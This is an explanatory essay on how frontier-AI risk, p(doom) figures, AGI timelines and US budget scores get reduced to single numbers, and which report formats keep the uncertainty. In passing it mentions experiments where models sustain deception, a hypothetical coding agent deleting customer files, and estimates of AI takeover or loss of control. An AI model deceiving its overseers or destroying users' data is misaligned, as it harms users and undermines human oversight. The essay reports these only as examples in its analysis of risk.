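# Single-number estimates of AI risk, why boards and regulators ask for them, and which report formats resist

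## What a risk assessment says and what a single number leaves out

An AI risk assessment is a written judgement of what harm an AI system could do, how bad and how likely that harm would be, and how far the developer's precautions reduce the risk. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, write these assessments about their own products. Company boards, legislators and regulators read them, and often want the answer as a single figure, date or word. The evidence usually supports a less precise answer, such as a wide range or a quantity that is partly unknown.

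*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During analysis, assessors combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood to determine a level of risk. During evaluation, the organisation compares that level with criteria it set beforehand and decides whether the risk is acceptable. A single number is most tempting at this point because the organisation needs a level to compare with its criteria. But the international standards that the paper reviews allow assessors to express a risk in words, numbers or a mixture, and to use several values instead of one.

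### Who writes the assessment and who acts on it

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's own subject experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weak points. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then approve the report and decide what it means for development and release. After that, the report goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares in the company's governance. Both must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. The public gets a version with some passages removed.

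Readers of a risk assessment have different decisions to make. Executives choose whether to release a model, delay it or add safeguards. A board that receives a finished verdict has to judge whether the executives reached it sensibly. Regulators want to know whether the lab has met its obligations, and members of the public may be deciding whether to buy the product or support a law. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, runs to more than a hundred pages, so a reader with ten minutes will see little beyond the summary table, which rates the risk of each of four kinds of catastrophe in a few words, such as "very low".

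Many assessments contain no probability of harm. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), labs currently name dangerous capabilities, specify precautions for each and test whether a model has those capabilities. The paper objects that capabilities are only the source of a risk, and that the amount of harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attempt and what obstacles they face.

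### Likelihood, confidence and two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a board asks how likely it is that criminals will use the company's model to shut down a power grid next year. "2%" is a point estimate, a single value for an uncertain quantity. "Between 0.1% and 10%" is a range. A distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values, for instance an even chance that the figure is below 1% and a one-in-ten chance that it is above 5%. Anyone who has the distribution can work out a range or a point estimate from it, but can't recover the distribution from either of those.

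All three describe likelihood, which is how probable the assessor judges the event to be. Assessors also express likelihood with words such as "unlikely", and some institutions publish a scale that ties each word to a numerical range, as US intelligence agencies do with seven bands. Confidence is how good the evidence and understanding behind the judgement are. Two labs might both call the theft of their model unlikely, one because professional intruders spent a year trying and failed, the other because nobody has tried. The first lab has better grounds for confidence, even though both judge the likelihood to be the same. Anthropic's February table separates likelihood from confidence in one of its four verdicts, on novel chemical and biological weapons: "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

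Uncertainty comes from randomness (aleatory uncertainty), which is chance variation in a process that people understand, and from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), which is lack of knowledge about the process. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives an AI example. Experiments may show that models keep up a deception 85% of the time, which is randomness with a measured rate. But experts do not know when a model would start deceiving people in the first place, or how society would respond.

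Lohn's main illustration is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The visible faces suggest a 1 in 3 chance of rolling a star. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, and the three unseen faces could have stars too, so the chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. If all six faces were visible, the estimate and both bounds would be the same number. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 therefore measures how much the person doesn't know about the die, which an answer of "1 in 3" leaves out.

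All the possible outcomes of a die roll are known, but *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk analysis, points out that nobody can list all the relevant events in this field, let alone attach probabilities to them. A range computed over only the scenarios that somebody thought of can therefore be too narrow, even if the analysts calculated it carefully.

An average can hide how little is known, even where the methods are mature. In a review of earthquake-hazard analysis, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, compared two ways of modelling a poorly understood site in the eastern United States. One assumes that earthquakes occur randomly and evenly across an area, and the other assumes that they occur on faults whose number, position and size are uncertain. The average hazard is about the same in both models, but the level of ignorance is very different,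 and that difference appears only in the spread of the results.

### Three models and one limit

Suppose a lab has three models for estimating the yearly chance that its AI system causes a catastrophe. They give 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and the assessors find the models equally credible. The lab's policy forbids releasing a system if that chance is above a threshold of 1 in 1,000, and the board asks for a single number.

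| Summary of the three models | Yearly chance | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle value) | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean (sum divided by three) | about 1 in 300 | No |
| Highest estimate | 1 in 100 | No |

The mean and the median are both calculated correctly, but they fall on opposite sides of the limit. The arithmetic mean is (0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001) ÷ 3, or about 0.0034, which is more than three times the limit. The median is 0.0001, a tenth of the limit.

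A good argument for the arithmetic mean is that if exactly one of the models is right, and each has a one-third chance of being it, the mean is the chance of a catastrophe next year. With three million such labs, a million in each model's world, there would be 10,000 catastrophes in the pessimistic model's world, 100 in the middle one's and one in the optimistic one's. That makes 10,101 in three million, or about 1 in 300. The median doesn't reflect the pessimistic model's 10,000 catastrophes, and would still be 1 in 10,000 if that model had given 1 in 2.

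That indifference is useful if the pessimistic model is a bad one, because that model supplies 99% of the arithmetic mean and one careless modeller could block every release. The decision therefore depends on how much credence the model deserves. If the other two models share the remaining weight equally, the mean drops below the limit once the pessimistic model's share falls under about 10%. A board that received only "1 in 10,000" would not know to ask what the pessimistic model assumes that the others do not, or whether that assumption is true. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, makes a similar case for keeping several models, since their disagreements identify the assumptions that matter most.

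A single yearly figure also can't be reliably extended to longer periods. If yearly risk stays constant, the three models imply a 63%, 1% and 0.01% chance of catastrophe over a century, which averages 21%. Compounding the mean yearly risk over a hundred years gives about 29%, and compounding the median gives 1%. The mean overshoots because each year without a catastrophe is evidence against the pessimistic model, and someone who has only the mean can't reweight the models to account for that.

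The Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, ran a contest inviting essays that might change its mind about AI risk. One entry, Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, surveyed 42 people about six steps leading to a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. Multiplying the average answers together gives 18.7%. Bates instead modelled the spread of the answers and summarised the simulated results with a geometric mean, which came to 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same results is about 9.7%. The Fund had offered 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction substantially, so one average fell below that mark and the other well above it. Bates thought the choice of average mattered less than the distribution, and recommended more effort to find out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. The survey was small and Bates acknowledged flaws in its wording, so none of these percentages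 deserves much weight, but the gap between them shows how much a single number can depend on the method used to summarise the answers.

Rules for combining probability estimates conflict most at the low thresholds where limits on catastrophe usually lie. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) proves that, for any two estimates, the arithmetic average, the geometric average and two other rules always give results on the same side of one half. At other thresholds, the results can fall on different sides. If one estimate is 1 in 100 and the other is 1 in 1,000,000, the arithmetic average is about 1 in 200 and the geometric average is 1 in 10,000, so only the arithmetic average exceeds a limit of 1 in 1,000.

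An appendix to another report from the National Academies makes the economic case for summarizing risk by the mean, because decisions based on the extremes of a distribution typically misallocate scarce resources. For setting limits, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* leans toward conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, which enforcing a threshold may call for. The two positions are compatible if the mean is used for budgets, which have to weigh one danger against others, and upper bounds are used for safety limits, which are meant to leave a margin. But if a policy sets a limit of 1 in 1,000 without naming the summary to compare with it, whoever picks the summary can decide whether the limit is met.

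### Wrong, over-exact and poorly supported numbers

Critics of risk figures often run together three complaints that call for different remedies.

If a lab estimates that its coding agent deletes a customer's files once in 10,000 sessions, and the logs show once in 500, the estimate was wrong and the lab can correct it. There are no such logs for catastrophes, and a later revision doesn't prove that the earlier estimate was wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The earlier rating may have been mistaken, or the risk may have grown.

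Reporting the average of the three models as 0.3367% would be false precision, which means stating an estimate more exactly than the evidence allows. The three estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, so the last digits mean nothing. Rounding helps, but giving a range helps more. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the problem is worst when people use scores to compare unlike risks or to allocate resources, because a small difference between two scores can then determine the decision.

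A single number can also hide weak evidence, and rounding it does not help. Lohn takes an estimate of 0.25 for human extinction from AI by 2100, which came from a group of "concerned" forecasters in an earlier study, and describes two states of mind that would produce it. In one, the evidence supports catastrophe to degree 0.25 and safety to degree 0.75, with no ignorance. In the other, the evidence supports catastrophe to degree 0.001 and safety to degree 0.003, and the remaining 0.996 is ignorance. The stated probability is the same because the ratio of evidence is one to three in both cases. A minister who heard "25%" could not tell which the experts meant, though the second is a strong reason to fund research before doing anything else.

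Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated risk, however small, holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is the chance that the argument is sound times the calculated risk, plus the chance that it is flawed times the risk in that case. Suppose the optimistic model, which gives 1 in 1,000,000, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the yearly risk given such a flaw is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes 1 in 100,000, ten times the model's figure.

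Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research "very low". *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. The rating could still be correct. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that forecasts of extinction are of no use to governments. That seems too strong for every use, since even a poor estimate can show where experts disagree, but it is a fair objection to a single percentage given without support.

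### When one number is enough

A point estimate is harmless when the decision would be the same across the whole range. The board could have used any of the averages if the lab's limit had been 1 in 50, which all three models would have met, or 1 in 10 million, which all three would have exceeded. Relying on a single number is safe only if the range reflects the real uncertainty and nobody later reuses the number for a decision with a different limit.

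There are good reasons to want a single figure. Release is a yes-or-no decision, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that numbers let people compare AI with better-studied dangers and see where they disagree. There is little direct evidence, though, that boards press AI assessors for a single figure. Anthropic's policy calls for an "overall risk assessment" without requiring a number. Institutions in other fields have explicitly asked for a single number, and in each case it matters who asked and why, what the experts supplied, and what the decision-makers lost as a result.

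## The Senate's p(doom) question and the forecast year 2027

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, began a forum on the long-term risks of AI by asking all the participants for their p(doom), researchers' slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* attributes this account to people in the room. One participant, who found the question "kind of surreal", told Axios that answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but would not give his own figure.

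The guests were likely to give widely differing estimates. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists fifteen outside participants, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, a venture capitalist and the head of a robot maker. In his prepared remarks, published as *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" but did not ask for a probability, so he either improvised the question or kept it out of the text.

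In its account, Axios did not link the answers to a bill. Schumer said afterwards that some participants had been less alarmed than he expected. The question may have been useful for quickly finding out who in the room was worried, but it was a poor way to estimate the risk. As Axios phrased it, the question concerned the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) "being disastrous for humanity". It did not set a date, define a disaster or specify what governments would do in the meantime.

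### The figures of autumn 2026

Schumer asked for his numbers, but people volunteered many of the others that reached politicians in 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed and added an estimate, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

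That is a lower bound. Two days later, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) gave the figure as simply 10%, which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had told the BBC was "a not unreasonable estimate". Hubinger had also written that the risk from existing models was "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relayed the BBC's reporting. The two statements are compatible because the percentage covers ten more years of development, but someone who sees only the percentage can't know that.

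On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports testimony from Coxon and Alex Turner. Turner had left Google DeepMind in June, and the council had subpoenaed him. Both witnesses gave estimates of the risk, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big it was. The table lists their answers with Hubinger's and two older ones collected in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

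| Person | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none reported |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported |
| Turner | "roughly one in three" | AI takeover | none reported |
| Coxon | "more likely than not" | humanity loses control of AI | "on the current path" |

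These estimates are for different events, so someone could believe both that loss of control is more likely than not and that extinction within ten years has a 12% chance.

Even people who hear a p(doom) figure correctly disagree about what it means. Axios explains that inside a lab, 10% can express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas most people compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she gave a p(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism, which bewildered experts. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after the September warnings. But in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a senior Democrat on one committee said anonymously that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

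### What two forecasting studies found

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. The participants were specialists, some of them in AI, and "superforecasters", people known for accurate forecasts of events such as elections and wars. *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, an unsigned wiki page, lists 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. For months they made forecasts and tried to persuade each other, with money as an incentive. Extinction forecasts for 2100 can't be scored until then, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

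| Chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but the experts differ more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times their lower one. A legislator who asked a randomly chosen AI expert would have had a one-in-four chance of hearing 12% or more and the same chance of hearing 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament.

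In a later study, the institute brought together a sceptical group and a concerned group to find out why they disagreed. Participants talked online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", events that would change their estimates if they happened and would mostly be settled by 2030. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold difference. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, still about 170-fold apart, and many participants did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Lohn used the 25% figure in arguing for a lower and an upper bound instead of a p(doom).

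Averaging the two groups' starting medians does not help, because neither the arithmetic mean (about 12.6%) nor the geometric mean (about 1.6%) is close to what either group thought. Hickman (2024), a former employee of the institute, reports in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that much of the gap between the groups came from differences in worldview. If so, more evidence about AI may narrow it only slowly.

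Larger surveys have a similar spread. The wiki page lists a survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers in which a minority with high estimates pulled the mean to 14.4%, almost three times the median of 5%. That survey asked about "human extinction or severe disempowerment", a broader event than the tournament's, so some of the variation between studies may come from the wording. The respondents also differ, so comparing the headline figures cannot separate the effect of wording from real disagreement.

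Lawmakers especially need to know whether a witness with a high p(doom) thinks a catastrophe can be prevented. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that some people have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't. Suppose two witnesses both say 30%, but one believes a treaty would cut the risk to 2% and the other believes it would change nothing. A lawmaker voting on the treaty needs to know about that disagreement, and the 30% doesn't show it. The page comes from people who are very worried about AI, so sceptics aren't the only ones who raise this problem.

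### Whether governments should use these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to someone who doubts it. The first is a record of similar events. Car insurers have one, but the stand-ins that people propose for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The second is a theory good enough to calculate from. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and can estimate how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe, but AI has no equivalent. The third is the forecaster's own judgement,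 but the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 tournament struck Narayanan and Kapoor as the same speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't make up for the missing reasons when the event is rare. They imagine a forecaster F who always gives the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F and G forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

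F and G then differ on only one question in a hundred. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). G's expected score is worse by about 0.00003 on the questions where they differ, or 0.0000003 averaged over all questions. Random variation in the scores is so much larger that it would take around a trillion forecasts to establish that F is better. It would still take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

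The result depends on the mix of questions, though. If both forecasters answered 1,000 questions about events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000, G's forecasts would imply that about ten of the events would happen, when most likely none would. A contest made up of such unlikely events would therefore reveal G's habit fairly quickly, so the claim that nobody could detect it is too strong. But success on those questions would be evidence of skill at forecasting AI catastrophe only if the events resembled it, and there is no record of similar events.

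Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to enter the field, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to raise their estimates. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low because, in their view, the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. Someone who thinks developers should have to show that their systems are safe would reject that view.

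They worry most about cost-benefit analysis. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. The case for halting AI development could depend on which figure a government uses, and no method exists for choosing between them.

Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus when writing the reply, answers that people forecast whether or not they use numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, and readers will disagree about what the word means. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI would increase the danger, and Hickman asks how large that increase would be.

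Numbers also let people say in advance what would change their minds. In Hickman's example, one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives such an attack an 80% chance, and would raise their extinction estimate only to 10.2%.

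The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it, already gives 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the person's original estimate of the overall risk. The error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had said "negligible" before the attack and "worrying" after it.

Hickman's best evidence that forecasts can inform decisions is a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The crowd's estimate was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The question had a deadline about a year away and an outcome everyone could observe, so it is much better evidence for forecasting wars than for forecasting extinction.

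Both sides accept that forecasters can show skill at predicting shorter-term progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would let governments use such forecasts, but warn about how they define their terms. Metaculus, for example, gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Hickman hopes that shorter-term questions will reveal whose understanding of AI to trust on the larger one. But Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed forecasts of AI progress in 2025, points out that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the tests measure little of importance. Checking their test-score predictions would not show which of them to trust on the larger question.

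On the evidence so far, a legislature should not use anyone's p(doom) in a cost-benefit calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high, which seems right. Applying either test requires a range of estimates, and studies like the institute's are among the few sources for one.

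### How "AI 2027" became a prediction

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake people. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the year by which he gave it an even chance of arriving, was 2027 when drafting began but had moved to 2028 by publication. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, had a median of 2031. Many readers took the title as a forecast of the year, although Kokotajlo and Lifland described themselves as "highly uncertain" in their forum announcement. A launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, answered "Sort of no" when it took up whether the team really expected events to move this fast.

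The year 2027 was closer to a mode, the single most likely year. The story also needed hundreds of specific details, each of them improbable. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland guessed that the team had assigned a probability of only 10% or 20% to the particular goals that its fictional AIs develop.

When AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the end of humanity. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the headlines, among them "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" from *Inc.* That headline had both the event and the date wrong, since in the scenario a misaligned AI might move against humans as early as 2030. Some articles also compared the old mode with a new median, which made the delay look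 like nearly four years, although Kokotajlo's median had moved by only about two and a half. The group accepted part of the blame, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | around 2030 | 2035 |
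| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts then moved earlier. In April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's shifted by a similar amount. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again and that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the scenario. By then, as a reader noted in a comment on the August post, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was November 2028, close to where it stood when "AI 2027" came out.

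Unlike the earlier figures, the August figure forecasts only what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. The group had never settled whether it was predicting that or what would actually happen, and its members had made different assumptions. Anyone who expects governments to intervene should therefore put the real date later than the published one.

Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* could not establish how likely the company thought this was. Phrases such as "we expect" suggest a probability above 50%, while other statements by Anthropic and Amodei suggest otherwise.

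### One forecast and several dates

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving that year, then 9% for 2028 and 8% each for 2029 and 2030. That makes 50% by the end of 2030. The forecaster spreads another 40% over later decades, with no year above 5%, and assigns the remaining 10% to "never".

| What someone might report | Date |
|---|---|
| Mode (the likeliest year) | 2027 |
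| Median (even chance by then) | end of 2030 |
| Mean | does not exist |
| Mean if AGI arrives, with post-2030 arrivals averaging 2040 | 2033 |
| Mean if AGI arrives, with post-2030 arrivals averaging 2080 | 2051 |

2027 is the likeliest year by a wide margin, although the forecaster gives a 75% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The forecast has no mean date because "never" can't be averaged with dates. Leaving out the 10% chance of "never" gives a mean, but it moves by 18 years depending on what the forecaster believes about the distant future, while the mode and median stay the same.

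The mode can also mislead by moving a full year when the forecast has barely changed. According to the same reader's comment, Kokotajlo's most likely year moved from 2027 to 2028 in August, while his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 fell only from 25% to 23%. A newspaper that reported the mode would have announced a one-year delay, even though the group said in that update that its timelines had become slightly shorter.

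A median also doesn't show how lopsided these forecasts are. For the programming milestone, one of Kokotajlo's three methods gave a 10% chance by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031. The 10% date is 11 months before the median, and the 90% date is 43 months after it.

Some forecasters avoid the problem by attaching probabilities to deadlines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%, and warns that these guesses are unstable. Brendan Halstead, who co-authored the group's earlier updates and first gave a personal forecast in August, thought the group's model was overconfident about the programming milestone. Halstead lowered the model's probability of reaching it by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90%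 to 80%.

Figures like these are more useful to a government because it can compare them with the deadlines for its own preparations. If a legislature needs until the end of 2028 to set up an AI inspectorate, the forecast in the example gives a 34% chance that AGI will arrive first. The legislature couldn't work out that chance from "2027" or "the end of 2030" alone.

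## Budget scores in the US Congress and the demand for one number

Nothing in US law depended on the p(doom) figures that Senator Schumer collected, but Congress has rules that depend on another uncertain number, a bill's budget score. To produce the score, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that works for Congress, estimates how the bill would change federal spending and revenue over ten years.

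The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to produce a cost estimate, or score, for nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves. According to a CBO primer (2025), the score is a specific amount, not a range, and generally reflects the middle of the distribution of likely outcomes. *Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates* (2014), by Douglas Elmendorf, then CBO's director, lists four parts of the budget process that need a point estimate: budget resolutions, which set ceilings; the tracking of approved legislation; the pay-as-you-go law, which discourages new laws that add to the deficit; and parliamentary rules, under which members can object to a bill that breaks a ceiling.

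Suppose a committee has $5 billion left under its ceiling. A bill fits if its score is $5 billion or less. If the office instead reported "between $2 billion and $9 billion", nobody could tell whether the bill fits unless the rule specified which part of the range to use. Ranges are also harder to add up. Point estimates can be summed without considering their errors, but the range for a total depends on how the errors are related. If each of a hundred bills has a typical error of $1 billion in either direction, the typical error in the total is about $10 billion when the errors are unrelated, but $100 billion when they all come from the same mistaken forecast of inflation.

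### The score of the 2010 health care law

On 18 March 2010 Douglas Elmendorf, director of the Congressional Budget Office, wrote to Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, that President Obama's health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over 2010–2019. The economist Charles Manski uses this score as an extended case study in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011). Elmendorf's letter was 25 pages long, but it did not indicate how uncertain the ten-year figure was or how the office had calculated it. The *New York Times* reported the figure without questioning it.

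The $138 billion was a small difference between much larger sums. The office estimated that the new insurance coverage would cost $940 billion. If it had cost 15% more and everything else had gone as forecast, the saving would have disappeared. Errors of that size are easy to imagine. Manski quotes another economist, Alan Auerbach, who wrote of the related task of estimating tax changes that an honest analyst could often report twice the published figure or half of it.

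Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, redid the calculation without what looked like budgetary gimmicks and concluded that the legislation would raise deficits by $562 billion. The two scores were $700 billion apart, and neither came with a range. Manski points out that Holtz-Eakin did not accuse the office of a logical error. They disagreed about assumptions, which a reader could not see from the totals.

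The law required states to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to most adults under 65 with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty guidelines. In 2012 the Supreme Court effectively made that expansion optional, which created a large new source of uncertainty because CBO had to estimate what the states would do. CBO explains that it estimated what share of the affected people would live in states with no expansion, a partial one or a full one, rather than predicting each state's choice. It assessed the probabilities and aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes.

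*The New ACA Score And The Perils Of Letting Cost Estimates Drive Policymaking*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that Holtz-Eakin put the net budget effect through 2021 at $22–80 billion if the six states then refusing to expand Medicaid kept refusing, and at up to $627 billion if every state refused. A range drawn up in 2010 might have missed this variation too, since it would have covered only the doubts analysts had at the time.

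Elmendorf's 2010 letter did give a range for the second decade, estimating that the legislation would reduce deficits by 0.25 to 0.5 percent of gross domestic product. He told Congressman Paul Ryan that a year-by-year projection that far ahead would not be meaningful, because people's health, their insurance and doctors' habits could change. Manski objects that insurance and doctors' habits could change soon after the law passed, so it makes no sense to express certainty for the first ten years and uncertainty from the eleventh.

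### Manski's proposal for two scores

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact conclusions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. It reflects a trade-off in which assuming more makes a conclusion more precise but less credible.

Two studies of cocaine policy from the 1990s illustrate the danger that each side in a debate will use whichever exact estimate suits it. RAND, a research organisation, estimated that a 1% cut in US cocaine consumption would cost $783 million through controls in the producing countries and $34 million through treating users. The Institute for Defense Analyses put the cost of intercepting the drug near its source at a few tens of millions. The White House drug policy director cited RAND's study in favour of treatment, and the chairman of a House subcommittee cited the institute's in favour of interception. A National Research Council committee,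 which Manski chaired, found that neither study was a sound basis for policy.

For budget scores, Manski proposes that the Congressional Budget Office publish a low score and a high score, calculated under different plausible assumptions. In a later paper, *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), Manski suggests publishing the 10th and 90th percentiles, or a fan chart, which shows a forecast as widening bands of probability. The low and high scores show how much the assumptions matter, but not how likely the true cost is to fall between them. Percentiles do indicate that likelihood, but someone must first assign probabilities to the assumptions. With either approach, the office could still supply a single number where a rule requires one, using a fixed convention such as the middle of the interval.

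British officials already did something similar when Manski made the proposal. The Bank of England had published fan charts for inflation since 1996, and government departments had to give a central estimate of the costs and benefits of proposed legislation, with upper and lower bounds.

People who had worked in the US government were sceptical. Holtz-Eakin told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased with interval scores. Others pointed out that members of Congress are rivals who have to decide together, and that better information sometimes leads such groups to a worse outcome. Manski accepts that this can happen but sees nothing in game theory that generally favours the current practice. The 2018 paper considers whether an accepted number might help people coordinate, and allows that such certainty may be useful in a few settings. Manski worries more that Congress will stop trusting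 the office if some disgruntled group exposes the exact scores as guesswork.

### The office's reasons and its current practice

Elmendorf had reasons beyond the budget rules for giving few ranges. Most of the office's models do not readily produce measures of uncertainty, the research behind them is of little help, and working out a range can take a long time. Ranges can also confuse the debate, because people "tend to cite the part of a range they prefer".

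CBO can build ranges where it has a long record of forecasts. Its *The Uncertainty of Budget Projections* used past forecasting errors to chart the likelihood of different federal deficits. Ranges are harder to build for single bills, because a score compares what would happen with the law to what would happen without it, and nobody ever observes both. That is a good reason not to invent a precise range. But if analysts can't tell how wrong an estimate might be, lawmakers should trust the point estimate less, and a score without a range doesn't show this uncertainty.

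The office's 2014 report on the minimum wage shows why a range is useful. It gave a central estimate that a minimum of $10.10 an hour would reduce employment by 500,000 workers, with a likely range from a very slight decrease to a decrease of one million. A supporter could quote one end and an opponent the other, as Elmendorf feared. But without the range, neither would have learned that the evidence was compatible with almost no job losses.

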